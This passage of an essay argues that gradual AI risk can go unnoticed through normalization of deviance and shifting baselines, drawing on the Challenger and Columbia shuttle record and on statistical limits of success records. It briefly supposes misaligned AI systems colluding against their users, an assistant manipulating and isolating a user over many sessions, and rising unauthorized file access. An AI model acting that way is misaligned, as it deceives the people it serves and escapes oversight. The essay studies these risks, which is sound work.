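# Shifting baselines and normalization of deviance in gradual AI risk

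## What the claim about slow risk says

Normalization of deviance and shifting baselines are two ways a group can come to accept a danger it would once have rejected. The first idea comes from the sociology of organizations and the second from fisheries science. Writers on artificial intelligence have used this kind of reasoning to question the common hope that if the risks from AI grow slowly, governments and companies will have time to learn how to control them.

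It is reasonable to hope that a technology that gradually becomes more dangerous should fail in small ways before it can fail in large ones. People can then find and fix the causes, and use what they learned when a stronger version arrives. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan disagree about how suddenly AI will change the world but share much of this view. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares the effect to an immune system, because if weak AI models spread first, people can build defenses that grow along with the models. Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, worries far more about sudden change, and for that reason would prefer that the main harms first emerge in smaller forms. Iterative deployment is a disputed release policy based on this hope, in which developers release AI systems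 in steps and strengthen safeguards in response to the problems that appear.

Both speakers attach conditions. Narayanan assumes that a clear warning would come in time, and thinks that if none came, the most likely reason would be too little measurement of the right kind. Cotra is unsure that defense would keep up, because powerful misaligned systems might work together against the people relying on them. But even if warnings come early and people measure them well, each may look so much like the last that nobody acts on it.

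### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. People judge each step by comparing it with the step before.
2. Each step passes that comparison, because it differs little from the step before.
3. No single event is bad enough to force a review of the whole course.
4. Attention fades as the steps go by.
5. So nobody ever judges the total change.

Much of the support for the first two premises comes from *System Effects*, a chapter by the sociologist Diane Vaughan on NASA's two space shuttle accidents. A first decision that succeeds, or at least doesn't obviously fail, sets a precedent that later decisions build on. Vaughan explains why competent people let each step pass. Some danger signals were mixed. A flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had solved the problem. Other signals were weak, arising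 in circumstances so odd that nobody expected them again. Others came so often that the repetition seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. Vaughan points out that a long build-up gives people more opportunity to step in, which is what the hopeful view counts on, but people at NASA did not take that opportunity.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) illustrates the third premise with a person who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who reads any one of them finds nothing wrong. Yet over many sessions the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make the alternatives harder to consider. Such harms have no vivid moment that draws attention. They are also hard to attribute, because the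 assistant may have isolated the user or an already isolated user may have turned to the assistant. Measuring them is hard too, because someone must first choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. Li and colleagues present this as a mechanism to investigate and do not claim that it is common.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by luck. A near miss could prompt a review, but AI may or may not produce any. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, leaves that question open and argues that society is in no position to make full use of near misses if they come.

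The fourth premise has less support than people usually suppose. Vaughan describes a familiar pattern in which attention rises after an accident, then gives way to daily work and old routines. But she adds that nobody can know how far this happened at NASA, where budget decisions by the White House and Congress also undid reforms. The argument could hold without the premise, because reviewers who stay fully alert but compare only neighboring steps will miss the total change just as surely. Fading attention matters because it makes people less likely to think of looking further back. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise.

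### Ten percent at a time

Suppose a rule allows each new release of an AI system up to 10 percent more unauthorized actions, such as opening files without permission, than the release before. The original version takes 10 such actions per million hours of use. If every later release reaches this limit, the rate after *n* further releases is 10 × 1.1ⁿ per million hours.

| Release | Unauthorized actions per million hours | Change from previous release | Change from original version |
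|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | +10% | +10% |
| 5 | 16 | +10% | +61% |
| 10 | 26 | +10% | +159% |
| 20 | 67 | +10% | +573% |

No release breaks the rule. Whoever reviews the twentieth compares 67 with 61 and sees what every earlier reviewer saw.

The early comparisons may not detect a change. If the developer tests each version for a million hours, it should expect about 10 unauthorized actions from the original and 11 from the first release. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by 4 or 5, so the test cannot show whether anything got worse. Between the original and the tenth release, the expected difference is 16, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6. The total change is easier to detect than any of the early steps, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check for it.

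A second rule, capping the rate at 15 per million hours, would have stopped the fifth release. A ratchet, which is a rule that makes a standard easy to tighten but hard or impossible to loosen, would have been stricter still. If a release lowered the rate to 8, the ceiling would drop to 8 as well.

### What an organization accepts and what people remember

Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for how an organization comes to accept as normal the signs of danger that its own earlier standard would have rejected. It does not require bad faith. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan went looking for a case of misconduct but found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure.

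In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) name four mechanisms that drive the process. First, production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle and gradually shifts the burden of proof from those who want to proceed to those who want to stop, who must then show that the step is unsafe. Second, past success gives false assurance. Third, structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's terms, means that the division of labor and the reporting lines keep people in charge from seeing how serious a problem is, even when nobody hides anything. Fourth, independent oversight erodes as regulators and the firms they regulate grow used to working together.

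A baseline shifts when people judge a worsened state against a recent state instead of the original one. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named shifting baseline syndrome in 1995, after seeing each generation of researchers take the fish stocks of its own early years as the baseline. Edge's *Shifting Baseline Syndrome* applies the idea to the cod of the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland. The fishery boomed for five hundred years, and as the stock declined, people kept taking the current state of the sea as normal. By 1992 the stock had collapsed, and the Canadian government closed the fishery, putting 30,000 fishers out of work.

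Normalization changes what an organization accepts, while a shifting baseline changes what people remember as normal. Either can happen without the other. Vaughan stresses that everyone at NASA knew the history of the problem that destroyed Challenger but had come to define the risk differently. A young scientist who mistakes a depleted sea for a full one has not accepted a deviation, because she doesn't see one. Better records would help the scientist a great deal, but the engineers already had the history. The two processes can also reinforce each other when staff change. Newcomers may adopt a practice without question, or they may object, hear the reasoning behind it, learn that "this is the way we do it here", and join in.

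Erosion of a standard means loosening a safety requirement, in text or in practice, without new safety evidence to justify it. Relaxing a standard that turns out to be stricter than the danger warrants is learning. Erosion in text happens through a material change, which is a revision that alters what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. Erosion in practice may happen through repeated waivers, each a formal permission to proceed despite an unmet requirement, while the text stays the same. For AI developers, the main text is usually the safety framework, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

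Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial way to tell erosion from learning. Over many revisions of such texts, changes that reflect learning should follow new safety information, while changes that reflect normalization should follow competitive events. They concede that the revisions so far, and the departures of safety researchers from AI companies, are consistent with either explanation.

### From a slipping standard to a catastrophe

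Slipping standards at one company don't necessarily threaten anyone outside it. It takes a further argument to link them to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes such an argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Under the *decisive* hypothesis, existential risk from AI comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

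Kasirzadeh's illustration takes place in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and infringements of rights have been wearing down economies and public trust for years. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises cannot coordinate a response. The final event is sudden here too, but the damage had built up beforehand, and an inquiry into the cyberattack alone would miss most of the cause. She also allows for local recoveries along the way, which could encourage the same mistaken relief as a shuttle flight that came back undamaged.

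The two hypotheses call for different kinds of oversight. She recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to prevent a decisive event. To guard against accumulating risks, she wants many bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. This is a real gap because without them, these bodies have no agreed point at which to raise the alarm.

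Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow path that needs no triggering event. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. As AI replaces that labor, the systems lose a reason to serve people, and a shift in one can cause shifts in the others. For example, companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to shape policy and opinion in its favor. Output may grow throughout, which would hide the loss of influence. The 10 percent example had an original number to compare against, but Kulveit and colleagues add that many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring the drift.

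Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual scenarios assume too readily that people would let the risk grow. He objects that Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the risk, and leave out the opposition, reflection and collective action that could slow or reverse it. The objection has some merit. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens' resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure would weaken the institutions people would use to resist, but they base this on incentives rather than on what societies have done. Jedlička's own historical analogies are, as he says, mainly heuristic. They make it implausible that nobody would object, but don't show that the objectors would win, or win in time.

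### A weak claim and a strong one

The argument can support a weak claim, that slow risk makes institutions fail in a distinct way, or a strong one, that institutions handle slow risk worse than sudden risk.

A few well-documented cases are enough to support the weak claim if they show the mechanism, in which approvals rest on earlier approvals and nobody reviews the total change. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters (Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say that such cases show how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of thirty-three studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to healthcare. This finding is broad evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

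The Effective Altruism Forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* contains an early version of the claim about slow risk. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concerns about the particle physics laboratory CERN received a similar review. Both cases had a clear threshold to cross. When capabilities grow slowly, the post suggests, researchers seem more likely to take each small step without weighing the risk every time. The post calls its examples very limited and, despite this concern, judges a gradual rise in AI capabilities safer on the whole.

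A proper test would start from a list of slow and sudden risks chosen without regard to how they turned out. It would define what counts as handling a risk badly, and control for the size of the danger, the cost of the remedy and the number of parties who must agree. Otherwise, researchers would mistake the effect of expense for the effect of slowness in cases such as climate change, which is both slow and very expensive to stop. Accident records introduce another bias, because investigators have no disaster to study when an organization catches its drift early.

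The weak claim is enough reason for anyone maintaining a safety standard to compare each release with the original as well as the previous one. The strong claim matters to anyone deciding whether slow AI progress is good news.

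## How to see that a standard has moved: the space shuttle record

A safety standard can move a long way without anyone rewriting it, so its current text is a poor guide to whether the standard has moved. It is better to copy out the original requirement with its date, list every later decision that affected it, including waivers, new classifications and changes to test procedures, and compare each decision with the original requirement rather than with the previous decision. Each entry should give the date, what people had just learned, what they decided and why.

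The history of the space shuttle's booster rockets is unusually well documented, which makes it a useful case for seeing how a standard moved. On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff because a seal in one of its boosters had failed. All seven people aboard were killed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the seal's history from memos, test reports, review charts and testimony.

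### What the design required

Technicians assembled each booster from steel segments at the launch site, connecting them at what were called field joints. Two rubber O-rings sealed each field joint, a primary ring to hold in the hot gas and a secondary ring as a backup, with putty in front to keep the heat off them. The joint that held the nozzle also had two rings. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the project.

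NASA's June 1977 program requirements required flight subsystems, with a few exceptions, to be at least *fail-safe*, meaning that they could suffer a failure and still complete the mission successfully. The joint's secondary ring therefore had to hold if the primary failed. The design was also based on the assumption that hot gas would never touch the rings, so the original allowance for burned rubber was zero.

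In a strength test that same year, engineers filled a casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the metal parts of the joint to press together, but the parts bent away from each other and opened a gap at the primary ring. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos, which a branch chief signed, warning of catastrophic failure and pointing out that the secondary ring could come away from the metal altogether. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the joint's movement would cause serious trouble.

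### The decisions, side by side

| Date | What engineers had found | What managers decided | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 1980 | The backup ring may not seal once pressure passes about 40% of the maximum | List the joint as having a backup | Tests so far were sufficient |
| Nov. 1981 | First erosion in flight, 0.053 inch deep | Keep flying | None at the next flight's reviews |
| Dec. 1982 to Mar. 1983 | New tests confirm that the backup cannot be relied on | List the joint as having no backup, then waive the fail-safe requirement | Earlier tests, and the record of a similar rocket |
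| Feb. to Mar. 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Accept some erosion | A damaged ring had sealed in the laboratory |
| Jan. to Feb. 1985 | Gas gets past the primary ring in two field joints, and heat reaches one backup | Call the risk acceptable | The 1984 review, short exposure and the backup ring |
| June to July 1985 | A nozzle's primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inch; its backup lost 0.032 inch | Impose a launch constraint, then waive it flight by flight | A higher-pressure leak test would catch bad seals |
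| Aug. 1985 | Headquarters hears the full history | Keep flying while working on a fix | Existing data, if all joints passed the leak test |
| Jan. 27, 1986 | Engineers warn against launching in the cold | Launch | The data were inconclusive |

Each decision looks like a modest extension of the one above it. Judged against the 1977 requirement, though, the joint was in doubt from the first row, since NASA conceded in its own listing that nobody knew whether the backup would seal, and from December 1982 the joint officially fell short of that requirement.

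The 1982 change of listing tightened the standard on paper. Yet Glynn Lunney, a program manager involved in approving the waiver, told the Rogers Commission that he had assumed both seals would work except when the dimensions of the parts combined badly. The waiver contained no such condition. Documents at Marshall and Thiokol still carried the old classification long afterwards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the second shuttle disaster, gives the two classifications in reverse order, so dated documents are a safer source for this kind of list than later summaries.

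Some new evidence supported the acceptance of erosion in 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed in a test. That left a margin of about 5 percent. After the accident, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, described the margin as a factor of two and a half. He used a different test, in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inch missing, and compared that with the worst damage yet seen in a field joint, 0.053 inch, instead of the predicted worst case. Both tests showed how much damage a ring could survive, but the requirement concerned what would happen once a ring failed.

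The response to the nozzle failure of 1985 made matters worse, because the August briefing made a known cause of ring erosion, the 200-pound leak test, a condition for safe flight. Crews checked each joint by blowing air between its rings. At low pressure, the putty could hide a primary ring that was not sealing, so NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, enough to blow through the putty. But holes in the putty let jets of hot gas reach the rings. In the first nine flights, only one field joint ring was damaged. After NASA began testing those joints at 200 pounds in early 1984, more than half of all missions had field joint damage. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent as NASA raised the test pressure. Thiokol and NASA witnesses agreed that they had understood the connection.

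The launch constraint had lost much of its meaning. A 1980 Marshall rule blocked launches over an open problem this serious until engineers had fixed it or had reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy testified that he understood a constraint as a duty to present the latest observations and check whether they were "within our experience base", so it was enough to show that similar damage had happened before. He waived the constraint for six flights in a row and, by his own account, for Challenger's last flight too, though the Rogers Commission found no record of that waiver. The constraint had never covered the field joints, one of which failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle, the field joint analysis should have been suspect as well.

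### How one acceptance became the next standard

Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a five-step cycle that recurs through this history: a danger signal, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. The events of 1984 fit this cycle closely. After the February flight, engineers found erosion in two joints. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall gave the problem a tracking number. The review compared the predicted erosion of 0.090 inch with the laboratory figure of 0.095 inch. On March 30, headquarters accepted the possibility of some erosion, and the next shuttle flew a week later.

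When worse damage appeared in January 1985, Thiokol prepared a detailed analysis that named cold as a factor. Marshall's version was 18 pages long, and the version at headquarters was a single chart. The chart described the risk as acceptable, cited the 1984 review, and did not mention temperature. It also relied on the backup ring, although NASA had formally declared two years earlier that it could not count on a backup ring in that joint.

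Each time reviewers accepted a deviation, it stopped counting as one, and the result became the standard for the next round. Once a review had predicted some erosion, an eroded ring seemed to confirm the prediction. Engineers then asked whether new damage lay within the range of earlier flights, and each safe return widened that range. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares this experience base to an elastic waistband. The process felt responsible to the people inside it partly because they were officially acknowledging the problem by recording it, analyzing it and signing for it.

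### Why the reviews didn't stop it

Production pressure shaped the joint before anyone built it. In 1973, NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and verification, but the agency chose it because its costs were lower. Later the pressure came mainly from the flight schedule. The Rogers Commission attributed that schedule to NASA. Vaughan traces it further back, to the White House and Congress, which held the budget down while annual funding depended on meeting deadlines.

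According to Vaughan, managers still cared about safety despite the pressure, and they always stopped flights to correct a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But the schedule did not allow the time and money for a full hazard analysis of an ambiguous problem. Such a problem could stay in a low category because nobody had produced the evidence that would have moved it to a higher one. In April 1984, NASA ordered a review of the seals, due at the end of May, but the final answer came 15 months late. In October 1985, Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report on the seal task force with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to it.

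Structural secrecy limited what senior officials knew. Flight reviews went from the contractor to Marshall, then to the shuttle program office at Johnson Space Center in Houston, and then to headquarters. At each level, officials depended on the people below them for the data and its interpretation. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the program office, but Arnold Aldrich, who ran that office, never heard of this one. Marshall had not classified the erosion as an anomaly either, so he received no anomaly reports about it. The budget for new test casings also bypassed his office.

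A problem could also disappear from the record. In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring issue in its tracking system, although no fix existed. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, told the Rogers Commission why: "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff entered the closure, which Mulloy called an error. As a result, nobody raised the constraint as an open item in the reviews for Challenger's last flight.

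Vaughan goes too far in claiming that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known about the problem, and the chief astronaut called the joint "the secret seal". But structural secrecy cannot excuse the headquarters staff who attended the August 1985 briefing, which the Rogers Commission found detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

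### The burden of proof on the eve of launch

On January 27, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would respond too slowly to seal the joint. In a telephone conference that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, described the soot he had seen behind the rings after the 53°F flight, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

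According to testimony before the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successes without it. The Thiokol team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued with photographs and a sketch until they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation.

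Normally, Thiokol had to show that its motor was ready to fly. This time, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified, and the engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. Nobody could have proved that, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. Thiokol's final position was that the data were inconclusive and that NASA should launch. Under the usual burden of proof, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

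Even the dissenters were using a standard that had moved. They offered 53°F as the safe limit, although the flight at that temperature had produced the worst leak of gas past a primary ring in any field joint. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, appealed to an older standard. He understood that the company had to qualify the motor for 40 to 90°F, so he could not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55. McDonald called this asinine, because so much propellant would barely cool even after several hours at 100 degrees below zero. Mulloy's interpretation kept the limit in force but meant that cold weather would almost never violate it.

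Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, chose not to tell Aldrich about the argument, although his deputy had advised him to. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched in that cold if he had known of Thiokol's 53-degree limit. The Rogers Commission noted with surprise that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

### Did managers knowingly gamble?

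The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted a growing risk apparently because they had got away with it before, and Feynman compared this to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan rejected this view after searching the archives for misconduct. She looked for broken rules, which she considered essential to misconduct, as she explains in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

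The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agrees with Vaughan, arguing that someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. But its agreement is not independent confirmation, because she wrote most of the relevant chapter of its report, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* points out.

Some of the best evidence for her reading comes from critics of the launch. In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly described the company's earlier policy as a "mistakenly accepted position" of flying "without fear of failure", which suggests a mistake rather than a knowing gamble. McDonald, who fought the launch in January, had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver, recalled the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the program.

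However, NASA followed its rules less faithfully than Vaughan suggests. Marshall did not tell the program office about the launch constraint, gave the first erosion no tracking number, and processed the 1983 waiver outside the formal control board, although representatives of the board signed it. The warnings were also explicit from the summer of 1985. Mulloy later told the Rogers Commission that the failed nozzle seal was an event "that we certainly did not understand", yet he had kept waiving the constraint. Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that a similar failure in a field joint would kill people. On the night before the Challenger launch, McDonald told Mulloy that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified range.

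Normalization therefore explains the years up to mid-1985 well. Managers had less excuse after that, but the testimony suggests they more likely discounted the warning than believed it and launched anyway. Mulloy and Hardy both gave technical reasons for expecting the rings to seal. "Should have known" is also compatible with Vaughan's account, since a manager can sincerely believe a danger is acceptable and still be negligent. Boisjoly thought the managers were under great pressure and had made "a very tough decision". He disagreed with it but never denied that it was theirs to make.

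### Foam before Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The original rule on debris was even plainer than the one for the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board records it as "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank", apart from normal wear caused by heat. NASA had designed the heat shield on the assumption that only tiny pieces would ever strike it.

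The first flight, in 1981, broke that rule so badly that technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. In June 1983, a piece of foam measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp, a fitting near the point where the tank meets the shuttle. NASA classed the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which meant someone had to resolve it or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the case once technicians had repaired the tiles. The paperwork did not mention correcting the cause, so foam could come off the same ramp again.

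After a larger piece of foam fell in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another decided that it was not a safety issue. By NASA's definition, an accepted risk had to be unlikely to recur. Over the life of the program, foam came off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images. Foam damage had become a maintenance expense, and NASA had budgeted for routine heat shield repairs from the start. After Challenger, NASA also adopted a new category, "in-family", for problems engineers had seen and analyzed before. The category was meant to free attention for new dangers, but as a result a problem also received less attention the more often it happened.

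In October 2002, foam from the same ramp struck one of the boosters and left a dent about three inches deep. A photographic working group recommended classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, as every earlier known loss from the ramp had been. Managers instead assigned an "action", with a report due in December, and then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's final flight.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, there was no record of growing alarm about foam like the one booster engineers had left before Challenger. This makes it even harder to believe that NASA knowingly gambled. It also means that dissent is an unreliable sign that a standard has moved, because by then almost nobody at NASA saw a deviation to object to. Comparing NASA's decisions with its rule against debris would have revealed the change even if nobody had objected.

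### What studies of other industries add

Both disasters happened at NASA, and Vaughan helped to interpret both. Sedlar and colleagues' 2023 review of thirty-three studies, which Barkett and colleagues cite, is the broadest evidence that the process was not unique to NASA.

But researchers usually study such cases after a disaster, so even a review this broad cannot show how often tolerated deviations end badly. Hindsight also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Shuttle engineers dealt with many anomalies on every mission and, unlike investigators, did not know which, if any, would lead to disaster.

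The term "normalization of deviance" doesn't always describe the same process. *Self evaluation tool*, a safety checklist from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, applies it to constraints that people knowingly violate without bad consequences. But the shuttle engineers Vaughan studied believed they were working within the rules. Studies that use these two meanings may be counting different failures, which call for different remedies.

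NASA's files could provide part of the missing comparison. The agency also stopped flying, sometimes for months, to fix problems such as faulty wiring. A study of all the shuttle's recurring anomalies, including those that engineers fixed and those that never caused harm, could begin to measure how often accepting an anomaly was a mistake.

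## How much a run of successes proves

On the eve of the Challenger launch, Lawrence Mulloy correctly cited 24 successful flights. Anyone who wants to loosen a safety standard or avoid a stricter one can appeal to a clean record in the same way, but simple arithmetic shows that a record of that length proves little.

### What 24 flights can rule out

If every flight carries the same chance *p* of disaster, and the outcome of one flight does not affect the next, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of *p* if it would make such a run less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.117, so the 95 percent upper bound after 24 flights without a failure is about 12 percent per flight. The record was still compatible with losing one shuttle in every nine flights. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of successes.

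The true risk was probably well below 12 percent, but NASA could not establish that from the count of successes alone. It would have needed 299 successes in a row to bring the upper bound below 1 percent. A bound of 1 in 100,000 would have required about 300,000, or a successful launch every day for some 820 years.

Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, says that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The probability of 24 straight successes was 0.79 if the engineers were right and almost exactly 1 if management was. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally plausible should have been only about 56 percent confident in management's after the 24 flights.

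Other rockets provided better evidence. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and counted 121 failures. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, so a failure rate of 1 in 50 per rocket means about 1 in 25 per flight. Even at that rate, NASA had a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a rocket failure.

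NASA officials rejected the comparison. They argued that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything". Yet officials also cited NASA's history of successful missions, which is itself a statistical argument, and a weak one. The shuttle had flown 135 missions and lost two by the time it retired in 2011, a loss rate much closer to the engineers' estimate than to management's.

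### What the damaged seals added

Counting each flight only as a success ignores most of what NASA had learned from it. Feynman pointed out that if the risk had been 1 in 100,000, NASA should have seen nothing but perfect flights. Instead it saw trouble and near failures, which would be expected if the risk were much higher.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley worked out how much could have been learned from those troubles before the launch. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), they used data from 23 earlier flights to estimate how the chance of heat damage to the O-rings varied with launch temperature, and found strong evidence that damage was more likely in the cold. They put the chance of a catastrophic field joint failure at 13 percent or more at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger launched. The corresponding figure for a launch postponed until 60°F was 2 percent.

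A University of Waterloo teaching example uses the teleconference before the Challenger launch to show the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. Managers looked for an effect of temperature only among the flights with damaged O-rings. Some of those had been warm and some cold, so temperature seemed not to matter. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the temperature cutoff was chosen after seeing the results. Still, the undamaged flights were informative once their temperatures were considered.

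The 13 percent figure is less certain than the trend. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the estimate extends the curve 22 degrees past the coldest observation, and the statisticians made it knowing how the flight had ended. But the case for waiting did not depend on the exact figure. The methods were also fairly ordinary. A committee of the National Academies applied trend analysis and a formal risk assessment to the same O-rings as a worked example for NASA.

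### When the risk grows with each release

The 12 percent bound assumes that the risk was the same on every flight. If the risk varied, the bound applies only to the average risk over the 24 flights and sets no limit on the risk of the next one.

Suppose an AI developer's first release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that chance doubles with each further release.

| Release | Risk of this release | Chance of no failure up to and including it |
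|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 87.8% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 76.6% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 27.8% |

In this example, the risk of failure is 0.1 percent for a developer's first release and doubles with each release after that. The developer has an 88 percent chance of seven successes in a row, so it will most likely approach the eighth release with a perfect record. That release carries a 12.8 percent risk, slightly more than the risks of the first seven added together. The record gives almost no warning of this, because seven successes would have been 99 percent likely if the risk had stayed at 0.1 percent, and no one can tell 99 percent from 88 percent by looking at a single run. The doubling is invented, but slower growth would only postpone the problem.

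Success can increase risk. In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue that repeated success and gradual acclimatization change what decision-makers believe about their chances of succeeding again. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, fine-tune the system as they try to learn from experience. For example, they trim a margin that looks wasteful because no flight has yet used it up. Each adjustment lowers the chance of success, and Starbuck and Milliken expect the process to continue until something breaks.

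The shuttle's main engines offer an example unrelated to the O-rings. According to Feynman, NASA first required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as the period it wanted to certify, and it later applied this rule to individual components. Then turbine blades in a fuel pump began to crack, in the earliest case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA dropped the factor of two and set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, the point at which inspectors had found a crack. Defenders of the limit cited one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

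Defenders also argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, although the Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack. By the looser definition, no engine had ever failed. A run of successes can therefore grow because people have changed what they count as success, so anyone who relies on one should check that the definition stayed the same throughout.

Starbuck and Milliken's prediction that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure is too strong as a general rule. Feynman found that standards had not slipped in the shuttle's flight software, where an independent group tested each new program as a hostile customer would and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. As Starbuck and Milliken would expect, managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests, saying they were unnecessary so late in the shuttle program. But the standards had held until then,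 so success doesn't have to lead to thinner margins if someone has the job of resisting cuts.

### From one AI model to the next

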